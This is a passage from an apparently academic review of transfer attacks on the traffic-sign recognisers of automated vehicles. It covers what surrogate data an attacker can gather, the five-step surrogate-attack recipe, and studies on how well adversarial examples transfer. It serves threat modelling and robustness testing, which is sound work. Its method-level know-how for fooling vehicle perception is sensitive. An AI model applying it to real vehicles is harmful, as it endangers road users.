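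Compression also removes detail. Alam and colleagues found that their YouTube videos had a median of about 0.07 bits per pixel per frame. An uncompressed colour image normally has 24 bits per pixel, more than 300 times as much. They could not obtain the original recordings. If the victim's network receives images straight from the camera, an attacker who works from YouTube has images of the right streets but with much less detail. Blurred faces and number plates add a smaller mismatch, since a car's own camera records them unblurred.

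A camera's mounting position matters because it determines the angle at which signs and lane markings appear to the network. Alam and colleagues note that research vehicles with specialised sensors may not share the viewpoint of ordinary driver-assistance cameras. Dashcams come closer, as most people fix them to the windscreen in broadly similar positions, but the YouTube collection also includes footage from trucks, buses and bicycles. *Towards Safer Cities* found no large public dataset for city buses, so anyone targeting an automated bus would probably have to film from a similar bus.

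The attacker has more control over region and weather. Traffic signs vary widely between countries, as Pavlitska and colleagues note, and most datasets cover only a few places, but an attacker usually knows where the attack will happen. In describing attackers' goals, Assion and colleagues distinguish a universal perturbation from one with "contextual scope", which only has to work in certain situations, such as on snowy or rainy days. An attacker who wants to alter one sign can photograph it from a passing car in the expected weather. A hundred such photographs may represent the relevant part of the environment distribution better than all of the developer's training images.

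The claim that gathered images come from the environment distribution is therefore nearly true of the scenes, but only roughly true of the images themselves. Physical attackers already optimise over varied brightness, distance and angle, which may compensate for part of the difference between cameras. An attacker who owns the same car model can remove most of that difference by recording from the car's own camera, where that is possible.

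### Whether the developer trained on similar images

Developers have a strong reason to train on images that resemble real roads, because the network has to work there. They also have reasons not to match how often each situation occurs on the road. Hours of driving on an empty motorway teach a network little, and the situations where its accuracy matters most are rare.

Suppliers of development tools openly describe curating training data. NVIDIA's product page *Autonomous Vehicle Data Factory* describes curation as using "the right data, not just more data", and lists rare events, edge cases and synthetic scenes among the material from which driving systems learn. Elsewhere, NVIDIA states that its own end-to-end driving model requires tens of thousands of hours of driving data. That is many times what it has released publicly. These are a vendor's general statements and give no proportions,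 and carmakers may differ in how far their training data departs from the distribution on the road.

The effect of selection is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let e(x) be the probability of image x under the environment distribution, and let w(x) be the probability that the developer keeps the image for training. The distribution of the kept images is then

p(x) = w(x) · e(x) / Z,

where Z is the average of w over the environment distribution and makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a certain roadworks sign appears in one of every 1,000 images from the road. The developer keeps every image that shows it and one in 50 of the others. The sign's share of the training set is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/50), or about 4.8%. Among 10,000 images, a developer who selects in this way has about 480 of the sign, and an attacker who photographs the road at random has about ten.

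This harms the attacker less than one would expect from the numbers. In the example, w depends only on whether the sign is present, so it has the same value for every image of the sign. It therefore cancels out among those images, and the developer's pictures of the sign have the same distribution as the attacker's. An attacker who wants to fool the network about this sign can photograph more roadworks. The class proportions would still be wrong, which could shift the surrogate model's boundaries relative to the victim's, but the attacker could correct them with a rough guess at the developer's proportions.

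Selection is much harder to imitate if it depends on the developer's own network. Suppose the developer keeps mainly images that an earlier version of the network misread. Then w varies among pictures of the same sign and is high for the dirty, tilted and half-hidden ones that the earlier version misread. To reproduce this selection, the attacker would need that version or a good imitation of it.

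Synthetic scenes are a further departure. If a share a of the training images comes from a simulator or an image generator with distribution g, the training distribution becomes

p(x) = (1 − a) · p_real(x) + a · g(x).

With a = 0.2, one training image in five shows a scene that nobody could have photographed. Besnier and colleagues mention that a test fleet cannot safely record dangerous corner cases, which is a reason to generate them. They have published their code and trained models, so an attacker could generate driving scenes too. The attacker's images would resemble the developer's only as far as their generators and choices of scenes match.

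An attacker cannot learn the developer's label set from photographs alone. Even within Germany, public datasets divide signs into classes very differently. Pavlitska and colleagues list three classes for the German detection benchmark GTSDB and 43 for GTSRB. Schwarzkopf and colleagues work with 220 classes from the German road traffic code, of which 120 occur in their recordings. A private developer may use yet another scheme.

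So the training distribution is unlikely to equal the environment distribution. A competent developer tries to include whatever is common on the road, then adds rare and artificial images. The training data should therefore cover most ordinary traffic photographs, except those showing conditions that the developer left out, such as the heavy snow that Cordts and colleagues avoided. A set of ordinary traffic photographs would still differ from the training data in its proportions and would lack the unusual cases.

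### Plenty of similar data, but not the private distribution

The main objection to treating traffic images as a substitute for the training data comes from Suya and colleagues, who argue that attackers are unlikely to be able to sample the private training distribution. They cite a study in which attacks became much less successful once the attacker's and victim's data no longer overlapped heavily.

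They accept the first half of Assion and colleagues' argument, that attackers can usually gather plenty of similar images. But they dispute that such images can be treated as images from the training distribution, and the developer's selection, synthetic scenes and label rules all support their objection. On their scale, a person who photographs traffic to attack a private sign recogniser would usually have "partial overlap". Reading "surrogate data" as a fresh sample from the training distribution therefore overstates what this person has.

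Secrecy about a dataset is weaker evidence for their side. Suya and colleagues treat the case of an attacker with no overlapping data as the closest match to commercial prediction services, whose owners conceal what they trained on. But a manufacturer that never publishes its training images has still trained its sign recogniser on pictures of ordinary roadside signs.

A proponent of the minimum can reply that defenders should plan for an attacker who has at least traffic images, even though having them doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. Assion and colleagues classify what attackers know, and in their scheme success depends on much else, including model knowledge and physical access. An attacker can always ignore some of the available images, so having more never removes an option. A system that withstands every attack feasible with traffic images therefore also withstands every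 attack feasible without them. A defender who assumes that the attacker has no images may approve a system that anybody with a phone and the necessary skill can defeat.

This reply is sound, but a minimum of unspecified quality is of little use to a tester. Suppose a manufacturer wants to test its sign recogniser against the weakest realistic attacker. It could train the surrogate model on images held back from its own collection. These come from the training distribution, with the right cameras and labels, so the simulated attacker is better equipped than a real one and the test is conservative. It could also use GTSRB, whose images date from 2010. The simulated attacker may then be worse equipped than a real one who spent a weekend filming with a current camera, and a low success rate would give false reassurance. The taxonomy would put both tests under "surrogate data".

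The evidence supports a defender assuming, at minimum, that the attacker has many unlabelled images of the relevant roads, taken with an ordinary camera, and any public labelled datasets for that country. The attacker could realistically also have images from the victim's type of camera wherever the vehicle is on sale. The minimum does not include the developer's selection rules, synthetic scenes or label scheme.

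Researchers on driving security rarely describe what the attacker knows about the training data in such detail. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 53 papers, nearly all from 2017 to 2021, and sorts their attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the system. Its definitions mention the design of the AI components, the model's weights and outputs, and the sensors' parameters, but have no separate grade for training data. It classifies 66.7% of the attacks as white-box and 9.3% as black-box. Perhaps the field assumes that attackers have road images, as Assion and colleagues do. A simpler explanation is that an attacker who already has the network's weights has little reason to ask about its training set.

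### Fields where even similar images are hard to get

Assion and colleagues claim this minimum only for driving and stress that realistic threats depend on the application. Comparing driving with other fields shows how much the argument depends on streets being public.

A threat model for medicine could reasonably include an attacker who has no data similar to the victim's. For example, a network that finds tumours in a hospital's scans processes images that require a scanner, so an outsider cannot simply photograph similar scenes. Some hospitals and research groups publish scans, but an attacker cannot easily add to them, and the patients, machines and settings may differ from the victim's. Suya and colleagues suggest that an attacker of a medical classifier might fall back on ImageNet, whose photographs of animals and household objects have almost nothing in common with a scan. For the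 hospital's own records, which contain diagnoses and histories, an attacker may not have even a distant substitute.

Suya and colleagues give face recognition as an example of a task for which good data are scarce. Pictures of faces are everywhere, but the useful ones are those taken under the same conditions as the victim's training images, with the same setting and background. An attacker may manage to get a few of these, but getting many is difficult. For example, the camera at an office entrance records employees from one angle in one kind of light, and outsiders cannot easily set up their own beside it. But on a public road, the attacker can drive the same route at the same hour as the victim.

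Some automated vehicles also have a camera that monitors whether the driver is paying attention. It records faces inside a private cabin, under the cabin's own lighting. Attacking its network is more like attacking a camera system at an office entrance, so the argument from publicly visible traffic does not apply. The argument also does not apply to automated vehicles that operate only on closed sites such as mines or container terminals.

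### Why an attack without data is no counterexample

Some attacks use no images from the victim's task. For their "no data" option, Assion and colleagues cite Du and colleagues, who start from an input unrelated to the task and adjust it by querying the victim. Calling traffic images the minimum may therefore look mistaken.

Assion and colleagues distinguish what an attacker has from what an attack uses, and the objection confuses the two. A person who runs Du's method against a car's sign recogniser can still photograph a sign. Refuting the minimum would require a plausible attacker of a road-facing camera who cannot obtain pictures of roads. A successful attack without data shows only that withholding images from the attacker would not have prevented it.

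Many attacks that appear to need no data also depend on data indirectly, through a downloaded pretrained classifier. In such cases, Suya and colleagues record the quantity of the attacker's initial data as zero but grade its quality by the images someone else used to train the classifier.

If attacks without data worked as well against driving cameras as attacks that use traffic images, the claim that traffic images are the minimum would still be true but unimportant. Research up to 2023 gives little sign that they do when the attacker cannot query the victim model. Among the no-query attacks they surveyed, Suya and colleagues found only one that succeeded with neither data nor a pretrained model. It manipulates the frequencies in the image.

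## Why a model trained on other samples can stand in for the victim

An attacker who has traffic images but can't query the victim model or access its weights usually develops attacks on a surrogate model and relies on them transferring to the victim. This works only if the two models share weaknesses, as networks trained on different photographs often do. The explanations for these shared weaknesses also indicate when the victim's own training images are more useful to the attacker than new ones.

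### The transfer attack step by step

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) describes a "classic recipe" for the attack, which has five steps when applied to a sign classifier.

1. The attacker gathers images. They have to show every class that the surrogate should distinguish, because a network can only learn what separates a stop sign from a speed limit if its training data include both.
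2. The attacker labels the images, or downloads a dataset that already has labels.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate model. Its accuracy on images held back from the attacker's own collection is easy to measure, but its resemblance to the victim is not.
4. The attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate, which takes the place of F in the optimisation problem. Since the attacker has all of the surrogate's weights, this is a white-box calculation.
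5. The attacker applies the perturbation to the victim's input.

Having the full training data would replace only the first two steps. According to Katzir and Elovici, about 30–70% of the adversarial examples in earlier studies of this method misled the victim.

Such percentages depend on what counts as success. An untargeted attack needs only a wrong output, while a targeted one needs the class the attacker chose. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which untargeted examples transferred easily but targeted ones rarely kept their target label. A transferred attack should therefore be more likely to make a car miss a stop sign than to make it read the sign as "speed limit 80".

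The rates also depend on how much the attacker perturbs the image. The attacker can stop as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake, or continue to the maximum allowed perturbation to make the surrogate confidently wrong. Demontis and colleagues continue to the maximum because confident errors transfer better. A perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, the border between inputs it assigns to different classes, may not cross the victim's.

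The surrogate does not need weights that resemble the victim's. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Suppose that, for some image, the first network has the internal values (3, 1) and multiplies them by the weights (2, 5), so its output is 6 + 5 = 11. The second has the same values and weights in reverse order, (1, 3) and (5, 2), so it also outputs 11. The outputs agree for every image, perturbed or not, so any perturbed image that fools one network fools the other. A change to the internal values does not carry over, since adding 1 to the first value raises the first network's output by 2 and the second's by 5.

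Gupta and colleagues then tested ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Perturbations of the image computed on one classifier worked about as well or slightly worse on the others. Perturbations of internal values worked much worse on the others. An attacker who alters a sign or a camera image changes the input, so the attack's success on the victim depends on how closely the two networks' outputs agree near the images under attack.

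### Early experiments with disjoint training sets

Transfer between training sets has been known for as long as adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and tested whether they depend on the particular training images. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in half. They trained two small networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third with the same layer sizes as one of the first two on the other half.

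For each network, they distorted the test images just enough to make it misclassify all of them, then gave the distorted images to the other two. The distortion needed had a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the test with every distortion enlarged to 0.1. The table gives the error rate for each direction of transfer.

| Pair of networks | Errors at about 0.06 | Errors at 0.1 |
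|---|---|---|
| Same training images, different layer sizes | 26.2% and 6.25% | 98% and 96% |
| No shared images, same layer sizes | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| No shared images, different layer sizes | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise, for comparison | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The networks misclassified about 2% of undistorted test images, and even the weakest transfer rate was clearly higher. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the examples stay hard for a network trained on entirely different images, but are considerably less effective. Sharing the training images mattered more than sharing the layer sizes at the larger distortion, but neither clearly mattered more at the smaller one. The experiment used only three networks, so it cannot show how much the rates would vary if the researchers retrained them.

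Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split the MNIST training images into five separate sets of 10,000. They trained five kinds of classifier on each set: a deep neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each of the 25 models, they turned 10,000 test images into adversarial examples and tested them on the other models of the same kind.

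Logistic regression, a linear method, was the most vulnerable, with more than 94% of the examples transferring between any two such models. The rate was at least 49% between deep networks and generally lower for the other three kinds of model. These rates are much higher than those of Szegedy and colleagues, but the distortions were also larger. For the deep networks, Papernot and colleagues used a method that shifts every pixel by up to 0.3, about five times the smaller distortion in the earlier experiment.

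This experiment shows that an attacker can succeed without sharing a single training image with the victim. It does not show how much sharing images would have helped, because the baseline for each model in the results tables is a white-box attack on that same model. Measuring that would require a second model trained on the same 10,000 images.

Papernot and colleagues also trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images, so the surrogate and victim had the same data but different learning methods. Transfer to the deep network ranged from 0.82% to 38.27%, and transfer to the decision tree ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%. The low end is partly due to a weaker attack, because the perturbations computed on the decision tree were about a tenth as large as the others. Still, having the whole training set does not guarantee transfer if the attacker chooses an unsuitable kind of model.

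Later experiments confirmed that attacks can transfer when the surrogate and victim are trained on separate samples. Demontis and colleagues trained victims on 5,900 images of the digits 8 and 9 and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, over ten random splits, and the attacks transferred between many kinds of classifier. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats models trained on the same dataset and models trained on different subsets of it as one category of transfer, much as Suya and colleagues do with their grade of complete overlap.

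### Aligned gradients

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered the first explanation of why attacks carry over to other architectures and training sets. It argues that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave largely linearly. In a linear classifier, the most damaging direction for a perturbation depends only on the weights, so two classifiers with similar weights are vulnerable to the same perturbation. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, which learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) also links transfer to perturbations that align with the weights.

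Demontis and colleagues turn the idea into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the image, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same image. Both point towards higher loss. If the perturbation d may have length ε at most, and the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the attacker's best choice on the surrogate is

d = ε · ĝ / |ĝ|.

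Applied to the victim, this raises its loss by approximately

d · g = ε · |g| · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the victim's weights would choose the direction of g itself and gain ε · |g|. The transfer attack therefore achieves a fraction cos θ of the white-box effect. With ε = 0.5, a victim's gradient of length 4 and a cosine of 0.6, the loss rises by 1.2, compared with 2.0 in the white-box case.

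In the experiments with 8s and 9s, when the cosine was higher, the perturbations on surrogate and victim tended to be more similar, and the gap between the error rates under transfer and white-box attacks tended to be smaller. Both correlations were statistically significant, and the same pattern appeared in a very different task, the detection of malicious Android apps. But no surrogate shared training images with its victim, and the pairs differed mainly in learning method and complexity. The results therefore support the role of alignment but don't measure how much shared images would increase it.

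Transfer success depends on which model is the surrogate and which is the victim, even though the angle between their gradients is the same either way. Katzir and Elovici cite a study in which success changed when the two models swapped roles. In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, transfer between the two networks with equal layer sizes was 43% one way and 27% the other at the larger distortion. The formula allows for this difference because it also contains |g|, the length of the victim's gradient, and a victim whose loss changes steeply is easier to fool at the same angle.

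Demontis and colleagues also measure how much the surrogate's loss at a given image varies when the surrogate is retrained on new training sets from the same distribution. If the loss varies widely, the attack may exploit a peculiarity of one training set that the victim does not share. The loss varied more for complex models. Simpler models, obtained by strong regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights or an irregular fit), made significantly better surrogates for every learning method tested. An attacker with surrogate data can thus reduce the disadvantage of not having the victim's training set by choosing a model that fits the surrogate data less closely.

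### Fragile features that the whole distribution shares

Gradient alignment describes how well a perturbation carries over from one model to another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similar gradients of models trained on separate images to patterns in the data. Some patterns predict the label well but change completely under a tiny perturbation, often too small for people to notice. Training reinforces the use of any pattern that lowers the loss, so a network learns these along with the shapes and colours that people use.

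"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each image. In an invented example, f measures a faint texture that averages +0.5 on stop signs (y = +1) and −0.5 on speed limit signs (y = −1). The average of y · f(x) is then 0.5, so the feature is useful. If a permitted change can shift f by 2 in either direction on any image, the worst-case average is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the feature is not robust and on average points to the wrong class.

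On this account, fragile features belong to the distribution rather than to any particular sample. Two developers who photograph different stop signs under the same conditions would both record the texture, and both their networks would learn it. An attacker who found the texture through a surrogate could use it against either network.

To test whether fragile features predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They started with images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a different class as the target for each image. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to the target class, then stored it under that label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" even though nothing in it visibly resembles a cat. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly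 labelled ones.

When Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly. In a stricter version, they gave every image of one class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently suggested the wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% in the stricter version, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. The new networks could have learned the correct associations only from the perturbations, apart from a little visible information that the researchers acknowledge can leak into the random version.

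Ilyas and colleagues' evidence on transfer is more indirect. They trained five architectures on the stricter dataset, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The better an architecture performed after this training, the more often adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. This fits the idea that transfer depends on learning the same fragile features, though five architectures is a small sample. They also cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which no good classifier can be learned. So some adversarial examples exploit something other than these features, but those examples don't help an attacker who relies on transfer.

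Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, challenge the claim that fragile features are generally useful. They trained models on datasets that contained only robust or only fragile features, using ordinary supervised learning and three methods that don't use labels. They scored each result relative to training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 under every method, while fragile features scored as low as 0.307. Li and colleagues regard fragile features as shortcuts for one kind of training.

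They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures under supervised learning, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. This makes the explanation narrower, but it still holds for driving, where sign classifiers normally learn from labelled images and an attacker would train a surrogate the same way. However, matching the distribution of images is not enough by itself. If a developer first trains on unlabelled driving video by one of the other methods, an attacker who trains only on labelled signs may find different weaknesses.

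*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), however, argues that robust and fragile features are entangled in a network, and uses this connection to produce targeted examples that transfer very well. The difficulty Liu and colleagues reported with targeted transfer can therefore be reduced. *Defense That Attacks* reaches the related conclusion that surrogates trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust rely on meaningful regions of the image that other models also use. Perturbations from standard models, by contrast, transfer well mainly between closely related architectures.

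### An illustration with two linear classifiers

A simple calculation illustrates how the size of the samples, the overlap between them and the match between their distributions affect alignment. It uses invented data, not measurements on real networks. The set-up resembles a model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, in which each class forms a cloud of points around its mean.

Each input is a list of 100 numbers, generated as

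x = y · m + noise,

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and m is the mean of the positive class, a vector of length 1. The noise adds an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1 to each of the 100 coordinates. The developer and the attacker each have n labelled samples and estimate m by averaging y · x over them. Each then classifies new inputs by whether they point towards the estimate or away from it. The gradients of such a classifier lie along its estimate, so the cosine between the two estimates is the cos θ of the previous formula.

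Averaging over n samples reduces the variance of the noise to 1/n in each coordinate. Over 100 coordinates, the remaining noise has an average squared length of 100/n, and each estimate has a squared length of about 1 + 100/n. If the two parties have no sample in common, their noise is independent and contributes nothing on average to the dot product of the estimates. That leaves the part they share, m, whose squared length is 1. Therefore

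cos θ ≈ 1 / (1 + 100/n).

If the parties share a fraction s of their samples, those samples put the same noise into both estimates, and the formula becomes

cos θ ≈ (1 + s · 100/n) / (1 + 100/n).

When s = 1, the training sets are identical and the cosine is exactly 1 for any n. The last column of the table covers an attacker who samples from a different distribution, whose mean also has length 1 but is at 60 degrees to the victim's mean. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the first formula is multiplied by 0.5.

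| Samples per party (n) | Identical training set | 20% shared | Separate samples, same distribution | Separate samples, mean at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Having the training set helps an attacker most when data are scarce. It doubles the cosine at n = 100 but adds only about 0.01 at n = 10,000. A developer may have 10,000 pictures of a common speed limit sign but only 100 of a rare warning sign, so an attacker who targets the rare sign has more to gain from a stolen copy of the data.

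For the rare sign, the attacker can't make up the whole difference by collecting more images. If the developer has 100 samples and the attacker has an unlimited number, the cosine rises only to 1/√2, or about 0.71. The attacker then knows m perfectly, but the victim's estimate still contains noise from its 100 samples, which the attacker could learn only from those samples.

A small part of the training set can be less useful to an attacker than a larger set of fresh images, so partial training data does not always rank above surrogate data. If the developer has 1,000 samples and the attacker has only 200 of them, the same calculation gives a cosine of about 0.86. With 1,000 fresh samples from the same distribution, the attacker gets 0.91.

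A larger perturbation can compensate for imperfect alignment. In this model, a transfer attacker needs a perturbation 1/cos θ times as long as a white-box attacker's to raise the victim's loss by the same amount. That is twice as long at a cosine of 0.50, 10% longer at 0.91 and 1% longer at 0.99. This fits the results of Szegedy and colleagues, in which transfer between models trained on separate halves of the data rose steeply once they enlarged the distortions.

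More data cannot correct a mismatch between distributions. With more samples, an attacker whose mean lies at 60 degrees to the victim's estimates the wrong direction more accurately, and the cosine never exceeds 0.5. In the table, 1,000 samples from the right distribution give far better alignment than any number from the wrong one could. An attacker with plenty of foreign dashcam video would gain more from better-matched images than from more of the same video.

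### What the linear model leaves out

In the illustration, anyone who averages the same samples gets the same classifier, but a neural network starts training from random weights, so the same data can produce different networks. Katzir and Elovici tested an attacker who knew the victim's training set, architecture and learning algorithm, and lacked only the weights. They trained one surrogate and 100 victims on MNIST that differed only in their initial weights, and computed 100 adversarial examples for each of 1,000 test images.

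How often an example transferred depended mainly on its starting image. An example's transfer rate, averaged over the 100 victims, had a standard deviation of 0.02 among examples made from the same image, but 0.18 across all examples. Katzir and Elovici conclude that attackers cannot reliably predict whether a particular example will fool a given victim, which matters to an attacker for whom one failure would have serious consequences. However, their method places examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where small differences between networks determine the outcome. Gupta and colleagues optimised for the target class instead, and found little loss of success between networks that differed only in their random seeds.

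Katzir and Elovici also argue that chance shapes the decision boundary most where training data are sparse, because training barely changes the initial weights that matter there. If so, a stolen training set helps an attacker less with rare signs than the linear model predicts. The attacker would know the victim's few images of the sign, but not the random choices that determined how the network classifies inputs that fall between them.

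Some attackers fool several surrogates at once to rely less on chance. Goodfellow reproduces results from Liu and colleagues, who optimised untargeted examples on four well-known image classifiers and tested them on a fifth. The fifth classified between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, depending on which classifier they left out. Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from more surrogates, but theirs all had the same architecture. Adding surrogates may help mainly when they differ from one another in ways that the attacker cannot match to the victim.

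The linear model also gives every image the same gradient, whereas a network's gradient changes from image to image. Two networks' gradients can therefore align well on clean, frontal signs and poorly on dirty or tilted ones. The cosine also doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. A cosine of 0.5 means the loss rises half as much as in a white-box attack, which may be enough to change some outputs but not others.

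The numbers of samples also do not carry over to road images. A 48×48-pixel colour image of a sign contains 6,912 values, but neighbouring pixels are closely related, so one cannot simply substitute 6,912 for 100. Photographs from one approach to a sign are not independent samples either. Demontis and colleagues found that their simpler surrogates transferred about as well with 20% of the surrogate data, or 1,180 images, as with all of it, but their task was to tell two handwritten digits apart.

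Finally, the two classifiers in the illustration use the same learning method. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of networks that detect faked images of people, found that the value of shared data can depend on the attack. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether the detectors had the same backbone, the main part of the architecture, while for another, shared pretraining and training data mattered more. The study suggests that the attacks exploit different kinds of similarity, but this is an interpretation because it did not measure gradients. It also warns that low transfer may reflect a poor match between surrogate and victim rather than a robust victim. A carmaker that tests its sign recogniser with a single, unsuitable surrogate could therefore wrongly conclude that the network is safe.

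## What changes as the attacker's data moves away from the training data

Surrogate data may contain different images of the same things as the victim's training data, divide those things into other classes, or come from another domain, such as X-rays instead of photographs. Researchers who study transfer often train the surrogate and the victim on the same public dataset, so they test none of these differences. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, consider the shared dataset an unrealistic advantage for the attacker, since companies often discuss what type of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. Their experiments vary the overlap in both images and classes. Suya and colleagues cite this study when they warn that attacks become much less successful without heavy overlap.

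### Varying the shared images and classes

Reducing the overlap between the surrogate's and the victim's training images can also leave the surrogate with fewer images overall, and then either change could explain a drop in transfer. Richards and colleagues avoided this by training every model on half of the available images. At 0% overlap, the victim gets one half and the surrogate gets the other. At 100%, both train on the same half and the rest is unused. With a dataset of 60,000 images, each model always trains on 30,000, and at 50% overlap the two models share 15,000.

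Each model learns half of the dataset's classes, for example 50 out of 100, and the proportion of classes that two models have in common varies in a similar way, from 2% to 100%. The models can share images only from classes that both learn, so the percentage of shared images refers to those classes alone. If two models share 5 of their 50 classes and every image in them, about nine tenths of each training set still differs.

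The surrogate and the victim have the same architecture, and the attacker cannot query the victim. The attacks are untargeted. Success is the drop, in percentage points, in the victim's accuracy on test images from the shared classes. Richards and colleagues ran each combination five times, with new random selections of classes and images, and averaged the results. The table gives the correlation between success and each kind of overlap. A value of 1 means success rises in a straight line with overlap, 0 means no such trend, and a negative value means success falls as overlap grows.

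| Dataset | Classes in the dataset | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (larger photographs) | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line trend accounts for. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which each have 100 classes, shared images account for about two thirds of the variation in success and shared classes for less than a tenth. On Fashion-MNIST the proportions are nearly reversed. On CIFAR-10, attacks did better with no shared images than with all images shared. The warning by Suya and colleagues therefore fits CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet well, but not CIFAR-10.

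Richards and colleagues have no theory that explains these patterns. The number of images per class may be a factor, though it doesn't explain why the correlation on CIFAR-10 is negative. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, although the photographs are similar in kind and size. In the linear example, having the victim's own samples helped most when samples were few, so shared images may matter more on CIFAR-100. Traffic-sign datasets may be closer to CIFAR-100 than their size suggests. GTSRB has about 1,200 images per class, but it includes 30 images of each physical sign, so an average class contains only about 40 different signs.

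A high correlation means only that attack success follows overlap closely. It doesn't measure how many points of success an attacker gains from more overlap. The pattern has exceptions even on Mini-ImageNet, where attacks lowered accuracy by 35 points when the models shared half of their classes and 75% of the images in those classes. This drop was larger than in any neighbouring combination, including those with more overlap.

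The perturbations were probably very large. Richards and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, that is about 77 of 255 brightness steps, which would be easily visible. They do not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, so some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to what the surrogate learned. The images were also small, at most 84 × 84 pixels, and a trial on part of ImageNet took too many resources to repeat. For driving, a more serious limit is that both models' images always came from the same dataset. The experiments vary how many images the attacker and the developer share, but not how similar their cameras, roads or collection methods are.

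### Why unknown classes make success hard to predict

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, success varied much more between the five runs when the models had few classes in common. A likely reason is that an untargeted attack pushes an image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach on the surrogate, such as a similar breed of dog. If the victim lacks that class, the same perturbation may not move the image across any of the victim's decision boundaries. For example, if the victim puts all speed limits in one class, a perturbation that turns "30" into "80" on the surrogate may not change the victim's prediction.

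This uncertainty matters because Richards and colleagues assume the attacker has only one attempt, since a failed attack would alert the defender. The attacker therefore has to plan for an unlucky combination of classes rather than rely on the average success rate.

A masked version of the attack reduces the uncertainty. At each step, it hides a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs and computes the change to the image from those that remain. It repeats this for 100 random selections and averages the changes. This keeps the perturbation from depending on any one class, so the attacker is in effect preparing for many victims with different label sets. With the masked attack, success on both datasets hardly depended on the number of shared classes and rose steadily with the proportion of shared images.

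The attacker can then run a single test, with few shared classes and no shared images, and treat the result as a lower bound on success. A defender can use the same test to estimate the risk. The method needs a lot of computation; the masked experiments took about 3,700 GPU hours. The bound holds only for mismatches like those in the test. If a carmaker splits its own sign images between a surrogate and a victim, the result may overstate the success of an attacker with a different camera.

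### Adversarial training when the classes differ

In adversarial training, a developer adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training images to make the network harder to fool. Richards and colleagues trained both the surrogate and the victim this way on Mini-ImageNet. These victims generally classified fewer attacked images correctly than ordinary victims did, by up to 5.9 percentage points. The gap grew as the surrogate and victim shared fewer classes (a correlation of −0.55), but it was almost unrelated to the share of images they had in common (0.01).

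They explain this by overfitting in adversarial training. The developer generates the training attacks on their own model, using that model's classes. An attacker whose surrogate model has different classes produces a kind of perturbation that the victim model was not trained on.

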